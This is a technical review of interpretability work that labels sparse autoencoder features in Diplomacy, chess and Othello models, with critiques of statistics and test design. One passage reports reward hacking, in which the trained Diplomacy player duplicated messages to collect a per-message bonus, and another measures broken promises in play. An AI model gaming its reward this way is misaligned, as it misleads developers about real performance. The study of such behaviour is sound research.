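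The features come from running transcripts of Qwen3's games through Gemma 3 27B and applying an existing sparse autoencoder to one of Gemma's middle layers. If a feature for Napoleon becomes more active over training, Qwen3 is writing more about Napoleon. This method cannot show whether Qwen3 has a Napoleon feature of its own or whether such a feature affects its orders.

The approach comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, who call the second model a reader. They use the autoencoder to tag text from any model with thousands of concepts. By comparing the tags on different models' answers, they found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Because a reader needs only the text, the method also works on a game-playing model whose weights are secret.

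Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took the other route, using mathematics problems instead of a game. They collected activations from a small Qwen model before and during training and fitted one autoencoder to all of them, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. The features that grew most were mostly about layout, such as line breaks and the marks around formulas. They then used those features to steer the model from before training. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% achieved by training. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

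Yan and colleagues have no equivalent test, because a direction from Gemma has no meaning in Qwen3's activations. The lack of a test matters for interpreting their results, since a new style of writing can appear during training without causing the player to improve.

### From 262,000 features to a few behaviours

The pipeline first cuts each transcript into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. Gemma processes each window, and the pipeline keeps at most the 100 strongest features on each token, which gives about 6 billion values. It then masks everything except the trained player's own output. Without this step, a feature for threats could become more active because the other six players had become more hostile.

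Next, the program reduces each feature to one number per game in four ways: whether the feature was active at all, and its maximum, mean and sum. If a feature has strengths of 0, 3, 0 and 1 on four tokens, the results are yes, 3, 1 and 4. The program then correlates these numbers with the training step, using either Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, or isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise or only fall. Features that score high on any of the eight combinations of summary and method become candidates for labelling.

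Some of these correlations may just reflect longer games. If the player wrote "our" once every ten turns throughout training, the total per game would still rise from about 12 to 22 because the games get longer. This problem affects the sum but not the mean. About 60% of all features correlated positively with training step, as one would expect if length had some effect. The sum, combined with Spearman correlation, also produced the highest share of features passing the later tests.

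A second problem is that all 900 games come from one training run. A habit that the model picked up by accident at step 10 and kept would correlate with training step as strongly as a habit that won games. Only further runs could distinguish between them.

A language model then labels the candidates the way Delphi does. For each feature, the model identifies the words that activate it, the contexts in which they occur, and what they reveal about the player. It also gives ratings from 1 to 5, including how consistent the words are, how consistent the contexts are, and how interesting the feature is for understanding the player. In the prompt's examples, possessive pronouns in alliance messages score 5 for interest and stray apostrophes score 1. Yan and colleagues discard features that score below 3 on interest.

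In the new step, Meta-Autointerp, a language model sorts the remaining features into groups called Meta-Features. Each group contains features that change in the same direction and seem to describe similar behaviour. One example in the prompt combines three features into "Alliance-Building Language", with a description that quotes words such as "our", "coordinate" and "I propose". Adding "increases with training" or "decreases with training" to the description turns it into a hypothesis.

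Grouping seems to matter more than discarding uninteresting features. When Yan and colleagues skipped the interest filter, about the same share of Meta-Features passed the main test. Single features did better when filtered, but still worse than the groups. Yan and colleagues also tried Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters as the reader and found no large difference.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues had language models summarise the games. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each transcript from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then combined the summaries for each training step. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 of these combined summaries and wrote 14 hypotheses. One run has only 25 steps, so the 50 summaries presumably cover both runs, including the one that failed. That would make it harder to see what changed in the successful run.

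### Napoleon, foreign languages and duplicate messages

The most memorable Meta-Feature is an imperial persona. The player, always France, increasingly wrote as Napoleon or a monarch as training went on, using royal titles and talking of empire. The group has four features, and the two for empire and royal titles jumped at step 13. Yan and colleagues checked the trend without the autoencoder by counting related keywords and measuring how similar the player's messages were to the labels. Both measures followed the features closely.

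Other Meta-Features describe ultimatums, formal non-aggression pacts and dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain". The player also switched into Italian, French and other languages more often, produced more garbled text, and made fewer errors with the game's commands. The summariser's hypotheses were broader and included a growing focus on attacking Germany, more deception, and fewer early eliminations.

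One feature tracked duplicate messages. The reward function gives 0.02 points per message in movement phases, whatever the message contains, so repeating a message is an easy way to earn points. This is reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward in a way its designers did not intend. While investigating this by hand, Yan and colleagues noticed that the player was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earn no points. A text search confirmed both patterns, and the features for the two patterns rose together.

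Yan and colleagues interpret this as a rewarded habit spreading to a similar but unrewarded action. That is plausible, but the player may simply have become more repetitive in general. Retraining it without the message bonus would help to test their explanation, because if the diary entries still multiplied, the bonus could not be the cause.

The features also distinguished the successful run from the failed one earlier than the rewards did. At each step, a linear probe used 20 features to predict which run a game came from. It was fairly accurate from step 6, whereas the rewards did not separate until step 9. Nearly all of the signal came from one feature, for correctly using the command that ends a phase, which the failed run never learned to do.

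A developer could act on this diagnosis. It is weaker evidence for an early warning system, because the probe was trained on games labelled by run, and any two runs will differ in some way, even if both succeed. A warning system would have to detect failure in a run outside its training data.

### Expert ratings and language-model judges

Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses on three experts, three language models and 32 volunteers. The table shows the results by source. The last column gives the number of hypotheses with which volunteers did better than the average without a hypothesis.

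| Source | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Language models: significant | Volunteers: more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) | not tested |
| Summariser | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |

All three experts had helped build the training environment. They rated 54 hypotheses without knowing the source of each. A helpfulness rating of 1 meant they would want to explore the hypothesis further, and a clarity rating of 1 meant they could easily apply it to new examples. They slightly preferred the summariser's hypotheses to the Meta-Features, and both did much better than single features.

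The language models had a harder task. Each received two 250-token samples, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and had to identify the later one, first without the hypothesis and then with it. Yan and colleagues used 50 pairs per hypothesis, pooled the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and applied McNemar's test.

McNemar's test uses only the answers that change. Suppose a hypothesis changes 40 of the 150 answers, 28 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. If the hypothesis had no effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would then occur about 1.7% of the time, so $p = 0.017$. Yan and colleagues call a hypothesis significant if accuracy improves and $p$ is below 0.05.

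Pooling the three models' answers makes this threshold easier to reach, because they all judge the same pairs. Once they had the hypothesis, all three agreed on 71% of the pairs. In the extreme case where they always change their answers together, the 40 changes above amount to about 13 independent ones, split 9 to 4, and $p$ rises to 0.27. The strongest Meta-Features, with $p$ values below 0.0001, would probably pass a stricter test, but weaker ones might not.

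Some of the other published $p$ values are hard to explain. For the single feature about diplomatic words such as "alliance", Yan and colleagues report a gain of 35 percentage points with $p = 0.071$. With 50 pairs, a gain that large should give a $p$ of about 0.02 at most, even with only one judge. Some of the tests may have used fewer pairs than stated, which would make it harder for those hypotheses to pass.

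The labelling instructions also gave Meta-Features an advantage. The grouping prompt requires descriptions that would help a monitor tell early samples from late ones, with specific words to look for, which is almost exactly the task used to test the labels. The prompt for single features requires only an explanation, so part of the difference between 90% and 45% may come from the prompts' wording.

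### Two ways of choosing the pairs

The way Yan and colleagues chose the samples is a bigger problem. Their main method, hypothesis-random, compares a sample of text where the feature was active with a random sample. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, the late sample is chosen to contain it. The alternative, random-both, uses two random samples.

The main method favours the hypothesis so strongly that a false one could pass. Suppose the player mentions Napoleon in 2% of samples, both early and late in training. Under hypothesis-random, the late sample always mentions Napoleon and the early one does 2% of the time. A judge told that "mentions of Napoleon increase with training" can pick the sample that mentions him, guess when both do, and be right 99% of the time. With two random samples, the same judge would be right 50% of the time, as it should be for a false hypothesis.

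If mentions do increase, from 2% of samples to 10%, the judge would again be right 99% of the time under hypothesis-random, but only 54% with random samples. The main method therefore mostly measures whether a judge can recognise the behaviour from its description, much like Delphi's detection score, and provides little evidence of whether the behaviour became more common.

In an appendix, Yan and colleagues compare the two methods and conclude that they give similar results. The average gain for the summariser's hypotheses was 8.3 percentage points with either method. For single features, it was 8.0 points with hypothesis-random and 7.0 with random samples. The researchers kept hypothesis-random because random samples need many more pairs to give a clear result, and because they wanted the volunteers to see relevant examples.

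However, the comparison does not include Meta-Features, which had by far the largest gains. The Meta-Feature for self-correction, in which the player interrupts its own reasoning with words like "Wait", gained 53 points, and the imperial persona gained 46.8. With random samples, a judge without a hint should be right about half the time, so a gain of 53 points is barely possible. Even a gain of 40 would require the behaviour to appear in most late samples and almost no early ones. The appendix therefore gives no reason to think that the 90% figure would hold with random samples.

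The evidence that these behaviours increased is the correlations with training step and, for Napoleon, the keyword counts. These measures don't depend on the judges, and they use the same games in which Yan and colleagues found the features.

### Labels that people could not use

The volunteers did the same task as the language models. Each answered questions about five pairs without a hypothesis, then about the same five pairs with one. The study collected 277 answers on 18 hypotheses, 12 from Meta-Features and six from the summariser.

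Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time. The best Meta-Feature, on dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised this to 100%, and the imperial persona raised it to 83%. But accuracy fell below 48% with five of the 12 Meta-Features and five of the six summariser hypotheses. On a simple average across hypotheses, Meta-Features raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, while the summariser's hypotheses lowered it by 17.

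The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. Each hypothesis received only about eight answers, and random guessing gets at least six out of eight right about one time in seven. The published gains also all use the same 48% baseline instead of the accuracy on each hypothesis's own pairs without the hypothesis, so a hypothesis that happened to be tested on difficult pairs would look worse than it was.

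The direction of the hypotheses may also have confused people. Three of the 18 describe something that decreases with training: errors with commands, trouble submitting orders, and early elimination. People were right 25%, 0% and 20% of the time on these, among the lowest results. They would score this low if they chose the sample containing the behaviour as the later one, forgetting that the behaviour was supposed to decrease. If so, clearer wording might fix the problem without changing the features.

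For foreign languages, the language models gained 34 points and people lost 28. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign language. They also say they chose the samples for this study using the features' activations. If both statements are true, the features were active on text that does not fit the label, so the label has low precision.

The 250-token length probably explains much of the summariser's poor result, because a decline in early eliminations isn't visible in so little text. Deception is also hard to spot, because a reader has to see both the promise and the order that breaks it. Duffy and colleagues checked for it directly, using one language model to pick out promises and a second to compare them with the player's next orders. A Qwen3 model with no Diplomacy training already broke 34% of its defensive promises and 62% of its promises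 to join an attack. A hypothesis about increasing deception would need to be tested against rates like these.

Even with these problems, the results are a reason to be cautious about relying on ratings. The experts rated the summariser's hypotheses as the most helpful, yet those hypotheses did worst with both the language models and the volunteers. Earlier work often used only ratings. For example, *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown patterns, cites a study in which raters found hypotheses from autoencoder features more helpful than those from other methods.

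### Adding the findings to a prompt

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours improve play. They gave an untrained Qwen3 model a prompt with ten behaviours to imitate, each with three examples from the training run, and had it play France. It scored 43.65 on average, 14.2% more than the 38.20 it scored with the normal prompt.

Yan and colleagues describe ten games in each condition and report $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$, but those figures fit 20 games in each condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a $t$ of about 2.06 and a $p$ between 0.05 and 0.07, which would not be significant. The 14.2% gain is also hard to interpret. Duffy and colleagues' score for this game adds the number of years survived to the number of centres held, with a bonus for winning early. If Yan and colleagues used the same score, much of the 38.20 comes from years survived, and the gain of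 5.45 points is more informative than the percentage.

The prompt also tests more than the autoencoder's findings. Yan and colleagues say that all ten behaviours came from Meta-Features, but the last two, a focus on attacking Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summariser. Several of the others encourage a more forceful style, and a general instruction to be aggressive might have worked just as well. Duffy and colleagues tried such instructions on a smaller model, Devstral-Small, which tended not to move its units. Telling it to attack and to stop holding its position raised its wins from three games out of ten to nine, without using any features. A fairer test of the Meta-Features would compare the prompt based on them with a general instruction of this kind.

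## Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT: labels computed from the board

A label that states a fact about a chess or Othello board doesn't need a judge, unlike the Diplomacy labels. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) first wrote the possible labels as code, then searched thousands of features for ones that matched them. No language model read examples or wrote descriptions.

### Two models and about 900 properties

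Chess-GPT, Karvonen's chess language model, has the same design as Othello-GPT, with eight layers and 512 activations for each token. Each token is a character in Chess-GPT and a square in Othello-GPT. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders on each model, using the activations after the sixth layer, where linear probes can already recover most of the board. Each autoencoder has 4,096 or 8,192 features.

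Most of the board-state properties are piece positions, 768 for chess and 128 for Othello. Chess has another 140 properties, for a total of 908. These relate to legal moves and strategy, and were partly inspired by the earlier probing work on AlphaZero. For each of the 64 squares, one property records whether the opponent threatens it and another records whether the player to move can legally move there. The remaining 12 describe the whole position, such as whether there is a pin, a fork or a check.

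Features in these models usually describe the board relative to the player to move, so they represent "my king is pinned" more often than "the white king is pinned". To avoid mixing the two players' perspectives, Karvonen and colleagues recorded Chess-GPT's activations only at the full stop before each of White's moves, as in "26.", where "mine" always means White.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how well single features match single properties. A feature $f_i$ counts as active when its strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest strength it ever reaches. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, a program finds the feature with the best F1 score, and coverage is the average of these best scores:

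$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(f_i, t; g)$$

In a made-up example, the list has two properties, "white pawn on e4" and "white knight on f3", and the autoencoder has two features. Feature 1 is active only when both pieces are in place. Its precision is 100% for either property, but it is active in only 30% of the positions with the pawn and 50% of those with the knight, so its F1 scores are 0.46 and 0.67. Feature 2 responds only to the pawn, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%, for an F1 of 0.69. The best scores are therefore 0.69 for the pawn and 0.67 for the knight, and coverage is their mean, 0.68.

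### Board reconstruction and automatic labels

Feature 1 scores poorly on coverage because it represents two pieces at once, but whenever it is active, both pieces are present. Board reconstruction counts this in the feature's favour, and it also labels features automatically.

The program goes through 1,000 games and calculates every feature's precision for every property. If the precision is at least 95%, the property becomes one of the feature's labels. Feature 1 gets two labels and feature 2 gets none. Recall plays no part, so a feature that is active in only a few of the positions with a knight on f3 can still earn that label. (An earlier search for board-state features in Othello-GPT had found only 9 out of 180.)

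The program then tries to rebuild the board in another 1,000 games, using only the labels of the active features. If $P(x)$ is the set of pieces that those labels predict in position $x$, and $b(x)$ is the set of pieces really there, the score is the average F1 over the test positions $D$:

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} F_1(P(x), b(x))$$

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, four pieces have moved. Suppose that feature 1, which covers the white pawn on e4 and the white knight on f3, is active, along with a feature labelled "black pawn on e5" and one labelled "black pawn on d6", which is wrong. Together the labels predict four pieces, three of them correct, and omit the black knight on c6. Precision and recall are both 75%, so the F1 for this position is 0.75.

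Using new games matters because a rare feature can get labels by chance. If it is active three times in the first set, all in the same game, every piece that stayed put during those moves will pass the 95% test. Those labels would mostly be wrong in other games and would lower the score.

### Trained models, random models and probes

The best scores for piece positions were as follows. The random models have the same design as the trained ones but keep their random starting weights.

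| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features represent groups of pieces, like feature 1 in the example. The gap between the autoencoders and the probes suggests that the autoencoders miss some of what the models represent about the board. The study's breakdown by property lists lower figures for chess pieces (0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction), so the values in the table are best treated as the upper end of a range.

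These scores leave out pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces have not moved, so a feature can predict most of the board just by tracking how far into the game record the model is. Karvonen and colleagues tested an autoencoder on Chess-GPT's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 with those pieces left out and 0.52 with them included.

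The same problem affects some of the strategic properties, as the comparison with the random model shows:

| Property | Linear probe, trained | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
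| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The 0.96 for having a queen is unimpressive because the random model gets 0.93. Queens tend to disappear as games go on, so the move number alone is a good guide to whether a player still has one. The 0.54 for being able to give check is no more impressive. If a player can give check in 35% of positions, a feature that is always active has a precision of 35%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.52. Any common property has a similar floor, so coverage needs the same random-model control as probes.

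Coverage can also be low because the autoencoder missed a property or because Chess-GPT does not represent it clearly. Linear probes scored only 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks. Karvonen and colleagues take these low scores as a sign that the model does not represent pins and forks linearly, in which case a better autoencoder would not find them either.

### p-annealing and other uses of the scores

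Karvonen and colleagues developed the two scores to compare ways of training autoencoders, including a new one of their own called p-annealing. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the feature strengths. p-annealing first raises each strength to a power $p$:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

Training starts with $p = 1$, the usual penalty, and gradually lowers $p$ to 0.2. At $p = 1$, one feature with a strength of 2 gets the same penalty as two features with a strength of 1 each. At $p = 0.2$, the penalty is 1.15 for the single feature and 2 for the pair, which favours using fewer features and reduces the pressure to weaken the ones in use. In early experiments, training that started at a low $p$, though simpler, tended to get stuck in poor solutions.

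Standard autoencoders trained this way had about the same coverage as gated autoencoders, a design that needs 50% more computation each time it runs. The new scores also showed that autoencoders with 8,192 features work better than those with 4,096. Older measures, based on sparsity and on how well the model predicts moves from the reconstructed activations, had shown no difference.

Other researchers have since used the scores. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses coverage with the same 768 piece positions. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its design matches others on both scores when up to about 150 features are active at once, but does worse with more. *Playing Dumb* selected its autoencoders for Maia-2 with a related test on 93 chess concepts, because reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether features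 capture anything about chess.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, each with roughly 220 features active at a time. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so equally sparse autoencoders can differ greatly in how useful they are for reading the board. The comparison is imperfect because five of the eight came from the earlier study and received their inputs on a different scale.

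### What a fixed list cannot name

The program can only give a feature a label that is already on the list. Many features respond to surface details of the text, such as particular characters, rather than to the board. Kutasov and Steinberg found that almost half of the features in one Chess-GPT autoencoder are strongly active mainly at one part of the notation, such as the full stop after a move number or the "x" that marks a capture. No board-state property describes these features, although a person reading the text would quickly see what they respond to.

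Other features are about the board but are more specific than the properties on the list. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate one that detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The list has a property for being able to capture the opponent's queen, but none for which piece can capture it.

A third feature is active for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and for a knight on e7 when White is to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank. Since the program checks only positions with White to move, the closest label it could give is "black knight on e7". That label is accurate for those positions but covers only half of what the feature does. A person found the better description by looking at examples with each side to move.

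### Thirty features for check

Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that the original study had rated as perfect classifiers for check. "Perfect" must refer to precision, since many of these features are inactive during most checks. Their follow-up took five days, and they warn that it may contain bugs.

They report that "many" of the features have a more specific meaning than check, without giving a number. Feature 3911 is for checks from a knight, feature 3168 is for a rook or queen attacking from the side, and feature 2794 is mainly for a bishop or queen attacking from the upper left. Features 614 and 2381 both seem to represent a rook or queen attacking from above, and they tend to be active together. Even these clear cases had some exceptions, and other features among the 30 were harder to describe.

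In the steering test that made king moves more likely, Kutasov and Steinberg set all 30 features to 30% of their maximum strength. In positions without a check, "K" went from very unlikely to the model's clear top prediction, so the features do affect the move as a group. Steering also made characters more likely that cannot come next in the notation, probably because some of the features belong to other points in the text. Kutasov and Steinberg believe that many of the 30 have no effect at the full stop before White's move, the only place where the original study measured them. They also tested the features individually but don't report how many matter.

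Kutasov and Steinberg's last experiment casts doubt on the label "the player to move is in check". Chess notation adds a "+" to any move that gives check, which is redundant because the position already shows whether the king is under attack. When they deleted the "+" and left the move unchanged, almost none of the 30 features became active. The king was still in check, so the label does not quite describe what the features detect. The features seem to depend on the "+" and, in some cases, to add information about the attacking piece.

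No score based on the board could have revealed this, because "the king is in check" and "the last move ended in +" are true in exactly the same positions in every normal game record. Comparison with the random model didn't reveal it either, since that model scored only 0.13 on check. Its score was presumably low because its sixth layer doesn't carry a "+" from several characters back in a form that one feature can detect. Finding the problem required a game record that never occurs in the training data.

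Without the "+", the model's rate of legal moves fell from about 100% to 60%. Kutasov and Steinberg expected a larger fall if the model had no information about the check, so some of that information seems to reach the output without these features. The model must be able to detect checks in some form, because it correctly predicts the "+" about 97% of the time.

In *Checking out models*, Yusuf reports a similar fall, from 99.3% to 57.6%. His team then trained the model further on 10,000 games with every "+" removed, and legal moves without the symbol rose to 92.2%. In Yusuf's interpretation, the model had relied on the symbol and now learned to compute checks from the position. Given the 97% result, another explanation is that the model could already compute checks when writing the "+", and the extra training taught it to use that information when choosing the next move. That would help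 explain why 10,000 games were enough for a model that had originally needed 16 million. Comparing the features before and after the extra training could help decide between the two explanations.

### Editing the board inside a chess model

If a feature represents a piece, removing the feature should make the model play as if the piece were gone. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They used their own 12-layer chess model, trained on 94 million Lichess games with each move written as a starting square and a destination square.

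Each test was an attempt to erase from the activations the piece that the model was most likely to move. The score is the share of the model's probability that goes to moves that would be legal if that piece were not on the board. For example, if the model was about to move a bishop from c1, a successful edit makes it move something else.

Edits with linear probes scored 88.8% on average. The study's summary gives success rates of 88% for these edits and 41% for edits based on autoencoder features. However, the unedited model also scores 41.0%, because it gives about 60% of its probability to the piece in question and the rest to moves that remain legal without it. The autoencoder edits therefore had almost no effect. Davis and colleagues describe them as only slightly better than no edit, though the difference is statistically significant, as even a tiny difference would be with about 400,000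 samples. If the samples were split evenly between the conditions, the published $p$ values correspond to gains of about 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points.

The effect of the probe edits depended on their direction, not just their length. They changed the model's first choice almost every time, whereas random vectors of the same length changed it in only about 1% of cases.

The autoencoder edits combined many features. One method trained a linear probe on the strengths of all 12,288 features and converted the probe into a direction in the model's activations. The other took the average feature strengths in positions with the piece and subtracted the averages in positions without it. The result is therefore not a direct test of editing with one well-labelled feature, such as "knight on f3".

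Davis and colleagues think the autoencoders failed mainly because their training doesn't reward features that correspond to pieces and squares, and less because they lost information. But their other results point towards lost information. Probes trained on the features recovered the board poorly, and most did worse than a probe given only the model's initial encoding of the latest token and its place in the game. An autoencoder's decoder is linear, so any linear probe on the reconstructed activations can be rewritten as a linear probe on the features. If the best linear probe on the features cannot recover the board, the reconstruction must have lost much of the board information that a linear probe could use. Unless the probes were badly trained, these autoencoders were poor, and better ones might allow better edits.

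### Why a matching feature can be a poor handle

Even in a good autoencoder, a feature can match a property and still be of little use for changing it. Feature 1 from the worked example has perfect precision for "white knight on f3", but subtracting its direction would also remove the pawn on e4. The feature is inactive in half of the positions with the knight, so ablating it there would change nothing. Where it is active, other features may carry the same information about the knight.

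A linear probe avoids much of this because its training data includes every position with the knight, whatever else is on the board, and it learns a single direction for that piece.

Probes that read the board accurately don't always edit it successfully either. The preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) reports that probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Its explanation is that very early layers do not yet contain the board, while later layers have already used it to choose a move. A late feature could therefore match "knight on f3" perfectly without influencing the move. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

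In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two Gemma 2 language models an input score and an output score. The input score is high if the words that activate a feature match the words associated with its direction. The output score is high if strengthening the feature makes those words more likely. Few features score high on both. Input scores are highest in the first half of the layers, and output scores in the last third.

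A feature that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair has the opposite scores, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. A label based on what activates a feature would make the first one look like the better choice for steering.

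Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the intended words. On a separate steering benchmark, it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. A similar selection for Chess-GPT would strengthen each feature labelled "knight on f3" in turn and keep those that make moves by that knight more likely.

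## Othello transformers: labels written as decision trees

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves, yet *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the whole board from its activations, as long as they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. A report from early 2024 found that a sparse autoencoder, which was not told what to look for, mostly did not find the same facts.

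### Nine features out of 180

The researchers trained their own Othello-GPT and an autoencoder with 1,024 features on its sixth layer. With three possible states for each of 64 squares, there were 192 facts to find. Probes did well on all except the 12 for the four centre squares, which left 180. For each of these, the researchers looked for a single feature with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the chance that a feature is stronger in a random position where the fact is true than in one where it is false, so guessing gives 0.5.)

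The nine features found all separated empty squares from occupied ones. This is the easy part of tracking the board, because a square outside the centre is empty until someone plays there. No feature passed the test for disc ownership, which can change many times in a game.

One reading is that the method failed, because the network does contain these facts and editing its activations along the probes' directions changes its moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) later added evidence for this reading. After a square's probe directions were erased from the activations, a newly trained probe did no better than guessing, so the network seems to hold no second linear copy of the board. The autoencoder also had known weaknesses. Removing a restriction on its weights and using earlier layers raised the count from 9 to 33. The network was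 poor too, with an error rate of 5% on legal moves against 0.01% for the original, but this was probably not the main cause, since another team got very similar results with the original.

Alternatively, the researchers may have been looking for the wrong concepts. By the later layers, the network mainly needs information about which moves are legal, and ownership of a single square matters less. The sparsity penalty also favours features for common combinations. One of the 1,024 features was active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, an easily understood pattern that was not among the 180 facts. Similarly, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a Sudoku network that represents the groups of cells constrained by the rules instead of individual cells.

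In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) found every type of feature that probes had found, including the current move, the owner of a square, empty squares and legal moves, in a smaller Othello network. This seems to contradict the earlier report, but one example is enough to establish a type, and they did not count how many squares had a feature. They also trained on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP layers, whereas the earlier report used the running total of all layers so far.

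The gap between coverage and board reconstruction in Karvonen and colleagues' Othello autoencoders suggests that both readings are partly right. The features represent much of the board, but as combinations of squares, so useful labels must be able to describe combinations.

### Zhang's network and its features

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) uses decision trees to label features. Zhang trained the transformer on about 5.7 million games of random legal moves on a 6×6 board. It has six layers with 128 activations per move. In positions with $k$ legal moves, 99.62% of its top $k$ predictions are legal.

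Each layer gets a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, both with 8,192 features. Every feature has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_0$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the network's error in predicting the next move when the transcoder or autoencoder stands in for the original activations, and $L_0$ is the number of active features. With any one of the twelve in place, the network's score falls by at most 0.33 percentage points.

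Zhang's conclusion that any features without a clear label must reflect the network itself, not poor training, is too strong. This loss rewards good predictions rather than accurate copies of the activations, and different sets of features could predict equally well. In layer 1, for example, 205 of the 820 transcoder features that ever activate are enough to keep the score at 99.5%.

### From a tree to a label

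A label can use any of about 700 yes-or-no facts that a program computes from the game. They include who owns each square, which discs the last move flipped, the last few moves, how many discs are on the board and how many moves are legal.

For each feature, the program collects equal numbers of positions where the feature is active and where it is inactive. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The program tries trees up to ten questions deep and keeps the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data. If no tree reaches 0.99, it keeps the one with the highest F1.

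Zhang numbers the squares from 0 to 35, row by row. The tree for feature 1935 of the layer 1 autoencoder asks two questions:

- Has anyone played on square 16? If yes, the feature is inactive.
- If no, has anyone played on square 17? If yes, the feature is inactive. If no, it is active.

Neither square is in the centre, so a readable label is "the last two squares of the third row are both empty". Its F1 is 0.994. In the game Zhang follows, the feature stays active for 27 steps and turns off when a player takes square 16. The search for 180 single-square facts would have missed this kind of combination.

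Other labels are more varied. One layer 1 feature is active near the end of the game, when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves. A layer 4 feature is active when the opponent has a disc on square 8.

### Results by layer

Zhang counts a feature as highly interpretable if its decision tree has an F1 above 0.99. The table also gives the share of features with an F1 above 0.90, calculated from the counts in the thesis.

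| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

At the stricter threshold, the share falls steadily from earlier to later layers. At 0.90 the pattern is much less clear, and the transcoder's last layer does better than its middle ones. Late features therefore often have an approximate label but rarely an exact one. Even the approximate labels can be hard to use, because many come from deep trees. A tree with ten levels of questions can have over a thousand endpoints, which is too many to read as a description.

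To find out why some trees fail, Zhang fitted a random forest of 100 trees that vote to each feature. If the forest succeeds where the single tree fails, the rule was too complicated for one tree. If both fail, Zhang attributes the failure to the list of facts. The forest alone succeeded for 13.3% of transcoder features and 7.7% of autoencoder features, while both failed for 13.1% and 20.0%.

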